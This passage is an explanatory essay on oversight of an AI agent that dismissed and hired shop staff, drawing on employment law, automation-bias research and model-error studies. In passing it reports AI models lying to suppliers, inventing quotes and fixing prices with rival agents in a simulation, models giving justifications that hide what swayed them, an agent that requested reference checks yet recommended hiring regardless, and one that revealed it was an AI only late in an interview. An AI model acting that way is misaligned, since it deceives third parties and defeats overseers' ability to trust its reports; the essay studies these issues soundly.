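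*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one large collection of test results, 71 on another, and 20 on a set of résumés they assessed. For the test questions, it measures how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Two related versions of Meta's Llama matched 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models, so an employer who chose them for a second opinion would have had no warning that they were close to duplicates.

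Those are extreme pairs, but the study found substantial agreement in general, and more among accurate models. Some of this may be harmless. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss mainly have a tempting wrong answer, and some of their shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Even so, the study changes how one should read Andon Labs' replay, because capable models would tend to agree about the dismissal whether they were all judging it well or shared a mistake.

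Legal questions are closer to an employer's problem than general test questions are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

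Fifteen models that were each right only 70% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would be right about 95% of the time by majority vote. The models here fell well short of that, mainly because they tended to be wrong on the same cases. A vote might also lose to the best model because it counts weak and strong models equally, but the weakness of some models explains little of the result here.

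A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how many independent votes a correlated panel is worth. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they count for about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Seven models with a correlation of 0.6 would count for 7 ÷ 4.6, or about one and a half. The correlation is again illustrative, but researchers have found losses on this scale. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI evaluation panels titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

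The calculation assumes that the models judge separately. An employer might instead show Luna's recommendation to a second model and ask whether it agrees, which is closer to how human review works. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how often a model adopts another system's mistakes in this situation. According to the paper, the chance of adopting a wrong answer depends on how much support the second model already gives that answer compared with the right one. The overall rate of adopted mistakes is the first system's error rate multiplied by the average chance of adopting a wrong answer.

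Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two agents are each wrong in 10% of cases and a second model reviews their decisions. One agent makes odd mistakes, and the reviewer accepts a fifth of them, so mistakes get through in 2% of cases. The other agent makes mistakes that the reviewer was already inclined to make, and the reviewer accepts three-fifths of them, so mistakes get through in 6% of cases. The agents are equally reliable, but the reviewer is a much poorer check on the one that resembles it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the same concern in its title. A human reviewer who thinks like the agent would have the same weakness.

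Agreement still has some value. If models from several developers, or several experienced managers, all rated a dismissal outrageous, an employer would be foolish to ignore them. Agreement also helps guard against random slips, such as a misread date, because a second judge is unlikely to make the same one. It helps little when the judges all have the same wrong information or lean towards the same wrong answer.

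Andon Labs' other replay shows how far agreement can mislead. When Luna looked to replace the dismissed employee, it favoured an applicant who, Barmann reports, was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment. According to TechFeed, the models recommended the hire in all 21 replays. The dismissal won at most 16 runs of 21, so the hire had more support from the models, but Andon Labs refused to make it. Nobody can know how the applicant would have turned out, but the models made their recommendation before anyone had spoken to a referee.

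Giving the models more information helped more than consulting more models. When Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed employee had done, the models changed course in 18 of the 21 runs and asked to check references before hiring. In most runs they later recommended the hire anyway, and only the company's demand for a confirmed reference stopped it. A referee can be wrong or too kind, but for reasons that have little to do with how a language model reads a résumé. Errors in a dated written warning in an employee's file would also have little to do with the model, and a reviewer would learn more about Luna's dismissal from such a warning than from the agreement of seven models or the imagined agreement of a human manager.

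## How can a reviewer judge whether a decision is ethical?

Andon Labs' promise to stop illegal or unethical decisions is hard to keep because "unethical" covers several largely unrelated faults. A reviewer can more easily answer four narrower questions. Is the decision lawful? Does it follow a rule the employee knew about? Was the procedure fair? Is the result proportionate to what the employee did, and consistent with how the employer has treated others?

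A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. In November 2024 the head of the Musicians Club, an online instrument shop, dismissed 99 of its 110 employees and freelancers in a Slack message because they had missed one morning meeting (Fortune, 2024). Employment in nearly every American state is *at will*, so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the dismissals may well have been lawful. They were also consistent, since everyone who missed the meeting got the same message. But nobody had a chance to explain, one of the 99 had started an internship an hour earlier, and few people would think missing one meeting justifies losing a job.

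Amazon's dismissal of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa in 2020 went wrong in a different way. Amazon said the two had repeatedly broken internal policies. They had also campaigned for better working conditions during the pandemic, and they accused the company of enforcing vague rules in a discriminatory way. The US National Labor Relations Board found the dismissals illegal, according to Insurance Journal (2021), but no trial had taken place, and the board would issue a complaint only if the parties didn't settle. A reviewer who checked only that the policies existed and that the two had broken them would have approved both dismissals.

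### The range of reasonable responses

British employment tribunals have judged ordinary dismissals for decades. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer needs a fair kind of reason, such as misconduct, and must have acted reasonably in treating it as enough to justify dismissal. Most of the tribunals' method comes from two appeal judgments.

In *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), a retailer had dismissed an employee whom it suspected of dishonesty over staff purchases. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employer had to show that it genuinely believed in her guilt, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and had carried out as much investigation as was reasonable in the circumstances. It didn't have to prove that she was guilty. The test concerns what the employer knew and did at the time, so an employer can pass it and still be mistaken about the facts.

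A reviewer who accepts an agent's recommendation in good faith easily satisfies the requirement of genuine belief. The requirements for grounds and investigation are harder to meet, because the reviewer may have only the agent's summary. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019). A line manager had invented performance problems to get rid of a whistleblower, and a second manager, who knew nothing of this, reviewed the file and decided to dismiss her for poor performance. The court held that the real reason for the dismissal was the whistleblowing, even though the second manager had acted honestly.

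Under *Iceland Frozen Foods v Jones* (1982), a tribunal judges the penalty by asking whether dismissal fell within the range, or "band", of responses that a reasonable employer might have adopted. It must not ask what it would have done in the employer's place. If one reasonable employer might dismiss a warehouse worker for a lapse and another might give a final warning, both decisions are fair.

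Tribunals have good reasons for this restraint. A manager knows the workplace and the people in it, while a tribunal hears about them months later from witnesses with something to gain. Tribunal members also differ in how strict they are, and an employer can't plan around the personal views of whoever hears the case.

These reasons are much weaker when a person reviews an AI's decision before it takes effect. Andon Labs was the employer, not an outside court. It could choose a final warning as easily as a dismissal, and nobody had yet lost a job. A reviewer in that position can ask which response is best, instead of accepting any that a reasonable employer might have chosen. Luna also lacked the close knowledge of a workplace that justifies deferring to a manager, or at least had trouble retaining it.

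Critics object that the range lets common practice set the standard, so a harsh dismissal can seem reasonable if many employers are harsh. *Haddon v Van den Bergh Foods* (1999) is the usual example. Mr Haddon had a drink at a ceremony where his employer gave him a long-service award, didn't go back to finish his shift, and lost his job. The employment tribunal thought this harsh but within the range. The appeal tribunal overturned the decision and criticised the test itself for protecting almost every dismissal that wasn't perverse. A year later the Court of Appeal restored the test in *Foley v Post Office*.

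Defenders can answer that the comparison is with a *reasonable* employer, and a tribunal can find that a widespread practice is unreasonable. How much this constrains employers in practice depends on whether tribunal members have any idea of reasonableness apart from what employers usually do. The range is still a stricter standard than the human-manager comparison as Petersson used it, because the imagined employer has to have investigated first.

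### Just cause

American union contracts usually allow an employer to discipline workers only for "just cause", and an arbitrator decides whether the employer had it. Many arbitrators have used seven tests that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s, most famously in *Enterprise Wire* (1966). He wrote them as questions, and a "no" to any of them normally meant the employer lacked just cause. The right-hand column applies each test to a case of lateness.

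| Daugherty's test | What a reviewer would look for in a lateness case |
|---|---|
| Did the employee have forewarning of the consequences? | A handbook or warning that the employee received and that mentions dismissal |
| Does the rule reasonably relate to the business and to the performance it can expect? | Whether the shop can open or run without this person |
| Did the employer investigate before imposing discipline? | A request for the employee's explanation, dated before the decision |
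| Was the investigation fair and objective? | Who collected the evidence and who judged it |
| Was there substantial evidence? | Arrival times set against the rota the employee had at the time |
| Did the employer apply its rules even-handedly? | Colleagues' late arrivals and what happened after each |
| Does the penalty fit the offence and the employee's record? | Length of service, earlier penalties and milder options |

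Daugherty added notes to the tests, and two of them closely fit Andon Market. An employer that has been lax about a rule may start to enforce it strictly, but should tell all employees beforehand. The manager who investigates may act as both prosecutor and judge, but may not also be a witness against the employee.

Employers have to meet a higher standard under just cause than under the British range, and an arbitrator who finds the penalty too severe can often replace it with a lighter one. Some arbitrators criticize the tests too. John Dunsford argued in 1989 that they make a judgement about fairness look more precise than it is, and that a single "no" shouldn't settle a case. He has a point, because a clumsy investigation doesn't make it unjust to dismiss a cashier who was filmed emptying the till. But for a reviewer with a file and twenty minutes, the tests are more practical than a general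 question about ethics, because most of them require a document and the reviewer can check whether it is there.

### Why procedure matters when the result is right

A fair procedure requires at least notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it and reasons for the decision. An obvious reason to require all three is that they prevent mistakes. In 2022 Amazon dismissed a New York warehouse worker named Cusick for "job abandonment". The company told Fortune (2022) that he had failed to return when an approved leave ended, although its staff had contacted him and extended the leave. Cusick blamed a discrepancy and suspected Amazon's automated human-resources system. He said that the company locked him out of its internal system without notice and that he learned of his dismissal only when he called the next day. Either side may be right, and a conversation before the lockout could have shown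 which.

A hearing can matter even if nobody disputes the facts. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school security guard had a felony conviction but had written on his job application that he had none. He said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour. The US Supreme Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must get notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before they lose the job, partly because the right penalty may still be open to argument.

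Psychologists have found that people care about procedure even when it doesn't change the outcome, as when an employee has nothing to add and would have been dismissed anyway. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

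Lind and other colleagues later interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had recently lost their jobs. Joel Brockner reports in a 2006 *Harvard Business Review* article that about 1% of those who felt they were treated very fairly in the process filed a wrongful-termination suit, compared with 17% of those who felt they were treated unfairly. Some of the second group presumably sued because they had stronger cases, so rude treatment alone can't explain the gap.

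Reasons seem to have a similar effect. Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. Management explained the cut at length and with evident regret at one plant, and announced it curtly at the other. Employee theft rose at both, but more at the second. Since there was only one plant of each kind, other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

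A procedure can feel fair without being fair. The students who spoke too late had no influence, and an employer could exploit that by holding polite hearings after it had made up its mind. The better argument is that a person who is about to lose their income is owed an explanation and a chance to reply, whether or not it makes them feel better. The Conversation describes a man named Diallo who lost his job because an earlier manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems then carried out the dismissal, and his managers could neither explain nor overrule it. That would have wronged him even if the dismissal had been correct.

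British law separates the question of whether a dismissal was fair from the question of whether a fair process would have changed the outcome. In *Polkey v AE Dayton Services* (1987), an employer made a van driver redundant without consulting him and sent him home the same day. The House of Lords held that an employer generally can't defend a dismissal like this by arguing that consultation would have changed nothing. If that is true, the employee may get less compensation, but the dismissal is still unfair.

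### The Andon Market dismissal

The decision was probably lawful, on the published facts. Employment in California is at will by default, and lateness is not a protected characteristic. But no account gives the reason for the lateness. If it came from a disability or a medical condition, Andon Labs might have had to consider adjusting the shifts first. *From Hire to Fire*, a law-review article, warns that AI-based firing can lead to wrongful-termination claims. A handbook can sometimes support such a claim, because an employer that lays down steps before dismissal may have promised to follow them. Where such a promise exists, California's Supreme Court held in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) that the employer needs a reasoned conclusion after an appropriate investigation, including notice and a chance to respond, which is close to the standard in *Burchell*.

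*Did the decision follow a rule the employee knew about?* Petersson called the attendance policy clear, but a reviewer would also want to know whether the employee ever received the handbook. The disputed written warning also matters, because the rule required one before dismissal.

Months of tolerance complicate this further. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a user-posted item on a Chinese news portal, reports that Luna once told the employee not to worry too much about being late. If that is accurate, the employee's own manager had nearly contradicted the handbook. British tribunals treat this as relevant. In *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos* (1981), the appeal tribunal accepted that a dismissal may be unfair if the employer has led staff to believe that it will overlook the conduct. Daugherty's note about lax employers has the same purpose.

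A clear written warning after the reassurance would have solved the problem, because the employee would have known that lateness was no longer tolerated. The same item mentions repeated warnings and extra training, but not whether they came before or after Luna's reassurance. And an employee told "don't worry" about being ten minutes late can hardly conclude that opening the shop 68 minutes late is fine.

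A reviewer should also have checked the late arrivals. According to The Next Web, Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. One lost rota can't explain all 17 late arrivals, but some of the first few might be excusable given the schedule the employee had seen.

*Was the procedure fair?* Least is known about this question. TechFeed mentions several formal conversations before the recommendation, and the employee may have explained the lateness in one of them. No account reports whether anyone put the full list of complaints to the employee, including the snacks and the ignored instructions, and asked for a reply before Andon Labs decided. Luna's advice to break the news in a conversation was considerate, but that conversation could not replace a hearing before the decision. It is also not known whether the employee could appeal.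 The Star, The Next Web, TechFeed and Pirate Wires all report the story without the dismissed employee's side.

Daugherty's objection to a judge who is also a witness applies if the staff member who told Luna about the earlier warnings also approved the dismissal.

*Was the result proportionate and consistent?* Being late for nearly three-quarters of one's shifts is serious in a shop that one person may have to open alone. Dismissal is well within the range of reasonable responses if the warnings were real, but much harder to defend if they were not, because Andon Labs had already waited months and could easily have tried the two-week improvement plan that Luna had offered as an alternative.

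Consistency is hard to judge with so few people. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired three employees before the dismissal, which leaves two colleagues for comparison. Luna and Mona forgave 27 late arrivals, and at least ten were by people other than the dismissed employee, if Andon Labs counted them the same way as that employee's 17. Some or all of those people may have worked under Mona in Stockholm. If some worked in San Francisco, Luna forgave their lateness too, though a colleague who was late four or five times would not be closely comparable to someone who was late 17 times.

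The co-worker who called the dismissed employee unreliable also told Pirate Wires that the employee was really strange to work with. That may be true, but it is no reason to dismiss anyone, and a reviewer who had heard it would need to make sure it played no part in the decision. Ynetnews reports that other staff described working for an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting", but these complaints are about the arrangement and don't show whether Luna treated people alike.

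The dismissal was probably lawful and its result is defensible, with the main doubt being about the warnings. It is unclear whether the dismissal was fair to the employee, because that depends on a hearing nobody has described. Petersson may have known the details of the hearing when he said the decision was not unethical, but the reasons he gave in public, that the policy was clear and that the manager was slower than a human would have been, don't address it.

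### AI employers in Anthropic's constitution

Ideally, the model would already have asked these questions before it made a recommendation. Anthropic trains Claude using a *constitution*, a long document about the values and conduct it wants from the model. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a newsletter item on the shop's first month, Petersson complained that the document "doesn't include anything around AIs being employers of humans" and called it "strikingly lacking any language about how AIs should be in autonomous settings".

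He is right about employers. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has no passage on hiring, supervising or dismissing people. It uses employment mainly as an analogy in which Claude is the employee, and says Claude should treat a business that deploys it roughly as it would a fairly trusted employer. The document does cover Claude giving instructions, but only to other AI agents.

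His second complaint goes too far. For long tasks with little supervision, the constitution advises Claude to find ways to ask a person questions, to prefer reversible choices and to take special care before destructive actions. Anthropic clearly had software work in mind, but the advice also applies quite well to dismissing an employee.

Several general provisions also apply to a manager's job. Claude should follow relevant laws and policies, should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, and should weigh fairness among other values. It should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how it differs from a human. This test also compares Claude with a human, but it is more demanding than Petersson's because the standard is an exemplary professional rather than common practice, and most managers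 are not exemplary.

The constitution distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation, but neither role quite fits an employee whom Luna directs, assesses and may recommend for dismissal. Principals include users, and a shop assistant who messages Luna for a day off looks a lot like a user with a request. A helpful AI tends to grant such requests, while a manager sometimes has to refuse. If the employee is not a principal, Claude should still be honest and considerate towards them, but needn't represent their interests. A model trained mostly to help whoever is talking to it could easily be lenient, though it would be speculation to blame Luna's leniency on this.

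Adding text to the constitution would not guarantee better conduct. Its guidance on honesty is already long, yet Sources reports that in Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, Claude models lied to suppliers, made up competitors' quotes and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models did. A passage on employers could still settle some practical points. The employee at the till told Sources that Luna didn't reveal it was an AI until near the end of her phone interview, which she found jarring. The constitution forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it discourages false impressions in general, but it has no rule on when to tell a job applicant who hasn't thought to ask.

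## Do human reviewers catch bad recommendations?

A reviewer who knows which questions to ask about a dismissal may still approve a bad one, because they read the recommendation before the evidence. Anyone who opened Luna's final recommendation would have read a verdict, a list of complaints and a milder alternative before seeing any attendance records.

### How a recommendation changes a review

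The AI's recommendation works as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. A reviewer who starts from a recommendation to dismiss an employee for lateness may reduce it to a final warning, but is less likely to ask whether the employee should be disciplined at all when the shop hasn't yet told its staff that lateness now matters.

The complaints also influence what the reviewer looks up. A conscientious reviewer would check the four Luna listed. Even if all four were accurate, the reviewer could still miss the lost rota and Luna's reported reassurance about being late, because neither was a complaint. If the employer wants a reason on file for the approval, the agent has already written one, but the reviewer would have to write any objection from scratch.

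*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Approving an unjustified dismissal would be an error of commission. The lateness went on for months without a warning from Luna, and apparently without anyone at Andon Labs stepping in, which looks more like an error of omission.

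Much of the early research was about flying. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only about 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to about 97% of them. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

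Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They attributed much of the bias to attention, since people check a machine less when other tasks compete for their time. An employer therefore can't assume that adding a second reviewer or telling reviewers to be careful will solve the problem.

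Following a machine is often sensible, though. If an agent is right nine times out of ten and the reviewer has no information the agent lacks, the reviewer can't do better than accept its recommendation. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore a useful tool because they have seen it go wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

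A dismissal for lateness involves both a factual judgement about whether the employee received a written warning and a forecast of whether they would improve after another one. If reviewers of dismissals behave like the people in those studies, they will defer to the agent on whether there was a warning, even though they could have looked that up.

### Biased hiring recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a biased AI changes the choices of people meant to check it. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

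Four of the five candidates were equally qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate had a work history suited to a different job. Participants who avoided that candidate had to favour one race, because they had to choose two people of one race and one of the other.

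Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, the first without AI. For the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced for one job, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants chose mostly White candidates.

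| AI's recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favour White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favour the other group about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's preferences. Participants resisted severe bias a little.

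A simple model gives a sense of how much they deferred. Suppose that a share *d* of participants adopt the AI's preference and the rest choose as they would have done without it. For high-paid jobs, an AI that always favoured White candidates should then produce:

share choosing mostly White candidates = d + (1 − d) × 0.493

The observed share was 0.904, which makes *d* about 0.81. The figures for the AI that always favoured the other group give the same value. So people behaved as if four in five had sided with the AI. For low-paid jobs, the same calculation gives 74% and 67%.

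These results undermine the test of asking whether a human manager would have decided the same. Without AI, the participants showed no significant preference for either group, so most of the bias in their later choices came from the recommendations. If an employer had asked them afterwards whether they agreed with the AI, many who would have decided differently on their own would have said yes. Reviewers can only say what a human manager would have decided if they have some idea of it before reading the agent's answer.

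The participants had a reasonable excuse for following the AI, because the candidates were equally good and it never led them to choose a worse one. A person with four minutes might as well let it break a tie. Nothing in the résumés contradicted the recommendations either. The experiment therefore shows how easily a bias can pass through a reviewer, but it doesn't show people overlooking a mistake they could have found in the file. It is the relevant test for a fault that looks ordinary, because each choice was defensible and the unfairness appeared only across many of them.

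In Wilson's data, participants choosing candidates for high-paid jobs still followed the AI about nine times in ten when it recommended only one group. That is bleaker than her summary, quoted by HR Dive, that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". However, each participant saw only one vacancy with severe bias and may not have recognised a pattern in two names.

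Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when it always recommended the other group. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, though few participants were probably professional recruiters.

Participants chose the unqualified fifth candidate in 345 of 2,300 screenings (15%), and the researchers excluded those results. The AI never recommended that candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected an obviously unsuitable person if the AI had recommended one.

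### What professionals did

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by an AI that discriminated, and others by one that its designers had programmed to be fair. According to the European Commission's summary, the professionals were equally likely to follow either.

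An earlier account, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible. If professionals followed a hypothetical 30% of the advice from both the fair AI and the discriminatory one, they would be ignoring most of it while failing to tell good advice from bad. You couldn't tell from their rate of agreement which AI they had used. But even a discriminatory AI gives plenty of harmless advice, so equal rates don't prove that the professionals missed every unfair recommendation.

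Unlike the Washington participants, the European professionals mostly did not copy the AI, perhaps because they had their own criteria or because their cases were less evenly matched. Their decisions were still unfair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that using the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it. Choosing a better AI therefore reduced bias, which the professionals' oversight of the worse one did not do.

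In an experiment where people make the decision themselves, those who ignore the AI use their own judgement. When people review an agent's decision before it takes effect, a reviewer who pays little attention will probably let it through.

### Whether written reasons help

Wilson and colleagues showed participants recommendations without supporting arguments. Luna, like any agent built on a language model, could also write a fluent argument for its recommendations. This ought to help a reviewer, who can check a reason such as "late for 17 of 23 shifts" against the attendance log but has little to check if the recommendation only says "dismiss".

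Reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people answering questions with an AI's help were more likely to accept its answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues compared explanations written by ChatGPT with passages from a search engine as fact-checking aids for 80 online workers. Those who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong.

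When the model instead argued both for and against a claim, people relied on it less, but still did no better than with the search results. For a reviewer of dismissals, the employee's file is the equivalent of the search results. Reading the agent's summary is quicker and may usually be just as good, but the review exists to catch the cases where the summary is wrong.

Explanations can still be useful. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks, and other work in which their effect depended on their type. People seem to gain most from an explanation when checking it takes much less effort than making the decision afresh. A reviewer can easily check a count of late arrivals, but has to go through the whole record to check a claim that somebody is "unreliable".

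A reviewer who checks every reason the agent gives still hasn't checked what it left out. For example, a dismissal could rest on four accurate complaints and still be unfair because a colleague did the same things and kept their job. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but didn't help them judge whether its output was correct.

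The stated reasons may not even be the ones that produced the recommendation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, for instance by having the user suggest one. The models often changed their answers to match and then justified them without mentioning the suggestion. Those models are now old, but the same thing could have happened with Luna. If Andon Labs' question about whether the employee was "really the right fit" tipped Luna towards dismissal, a reviewer would have needed to see the earlier messages to find out, because a list of complaints about lateness and snacks would not have shown it.

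### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised a family's official records as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

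Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made the software read a family's history as zero when the records showed otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers were clearly using the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but chose different kinds of reports. Of the cases that correct scores would have labelled mandatory, they investigated 58% before and 71% after.

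However, the workers didn't follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Later visits to the families suggest that the call workers were right. In that middle range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers may have read the same records, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but it shows that the call workers were not ignoring the tool at random.

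The workers did less well when the tool exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the false labels, far better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, but they also overrode many correct labels. Dividing 66 by 57 gives an approval ratio of about 1.16, or slightly more if the 66% excludes the false labels. By that measure, agreement with a mandatory label was weak evidence that the label was correct.

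The ratio is a little unfair to the workers, because a high score was only one reason to investigate, and a worker could properly close a case because another investigation had just finished. "Wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one. Some differences arose because information about a case changed later, so a worker who had already heard the new details by phone would seem to have spotted an error in the tool.

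It makes sense that the workers did better on scores that were too low, because closing a call by mistake could leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation is intrusive but usually less harmful. The same paper mentions judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations with human calculation errors. They tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Reviewers in different jobs apparently notice different errors, so reviewers who catch one kind of mistake may not catch its opposite.

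Another hopeful result comes from recruiting. A comparison of human, AI and combined searches for job candidates found that recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than the AI's alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people themselves. Because they could add candidates as well as accept or reject them, they could correct a skewed list even if no single suggestion on it was wrong.

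### Why some reviewers caught more

The experiments differ in what was wrong and whether a reviewer could have found it by looking at a single case. The table includes Anthropic's test of coding permissions and *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues.

| Study | Fault | Could a reviewer find it in one case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, moderate bias | Favoured one racial group among equals | No, each choice looked ordinary | People matched the AI's bias |
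| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Recommended only one group | Perhaps, from the names | People mostly followed it |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Discriminatory advice | Probably hard to see in most cases | People followed it as often as fair advice |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Miscalculated risk score | Yes, from the call and the records | People corrected many low scores and fewer high ones |
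| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category for a breast scan | Yes, with training | Experts resisted more than beginners |
| Anthropic | Dangerous command | Yes, by reading it | 86.4% of testers approved it |

Unlike Wilson's participants, the call workers had information from outside the recommendation. They heard the caller and could open the records the tool had misread. A résumé screener who suspected the AI of bias could only look again at the same five résumés.

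The tool also displayed a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that listing the inputs might have revealed the fault, but might equally have discouraged workers from opening the original records. A reviewer who receives a tidy history of an employee's lateness faces the same temptation to skip the original records.

Experts catch more bad recommendations than beginners do, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for breast scans that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both beginners and experts chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, beginners were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, even though the evidence was in the image in front of them.

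The call workers also had the advantage of learning to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would do as well. An organisation that replaces its managers with an agent may face this problem within a few years, when its reviewers have never handled a dismissal from start to finish themselves.

Time and attention also matter. Wilson's participants had under a minute for each résumé, a limit chosen to resemble real screening. The coding testers could take longer, but had approved so many harmless requests that most missed a plainly dangerous one. Reviewers can therefore miss an obvious fault because they have stopped reading what they approve.

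Experiments may also overstate how alert reviewers are, because the machines in them make so many errors. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people whose automated monitor had a steady failure rate caught about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between good and bad periods caught about four-fifths. Reviewers could therefore be less likely to notice an agent's first unfair dismissal if it has handled months of routine decisions well. But a real manager has more to lose than an online participant who earns a few dollars, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias.

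### The hire that Andon Labs stopped

Andon Labs' reviewers did overrule Luna on another personnel decision. They rejected the replacement candidate whom Luna and the models in all 21 replays had favoured. After a reminder about the dismissed employee, the models asked to check references in 18 runs, but in 17 they recommended the hire even though nobody had reached a referee.

If TechFeed's figures describe the same 21 replays throughout, then in at least 14 of them (18 + 17 − 21) the model both requested references and recommended hiring without a reference. The models had learned to request the check without making their recommendations depend on the result. Human reviewers can do the same by completing a checklist and then approving the recommendation regardless of the answers.

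Andon Labs changed the outcome by making one confirmed reference a condition of the job. It then only had to check whether a referee had confirmed anything, and none had. It didn't have to decide whether Luna had judged the applicant's character well, or whether frequent job changes show experience or unreliability. A reference would also have provided information from someone other than Luna or the applicant, much as the hotline's callers gave the screeners information that the tool didn't have.

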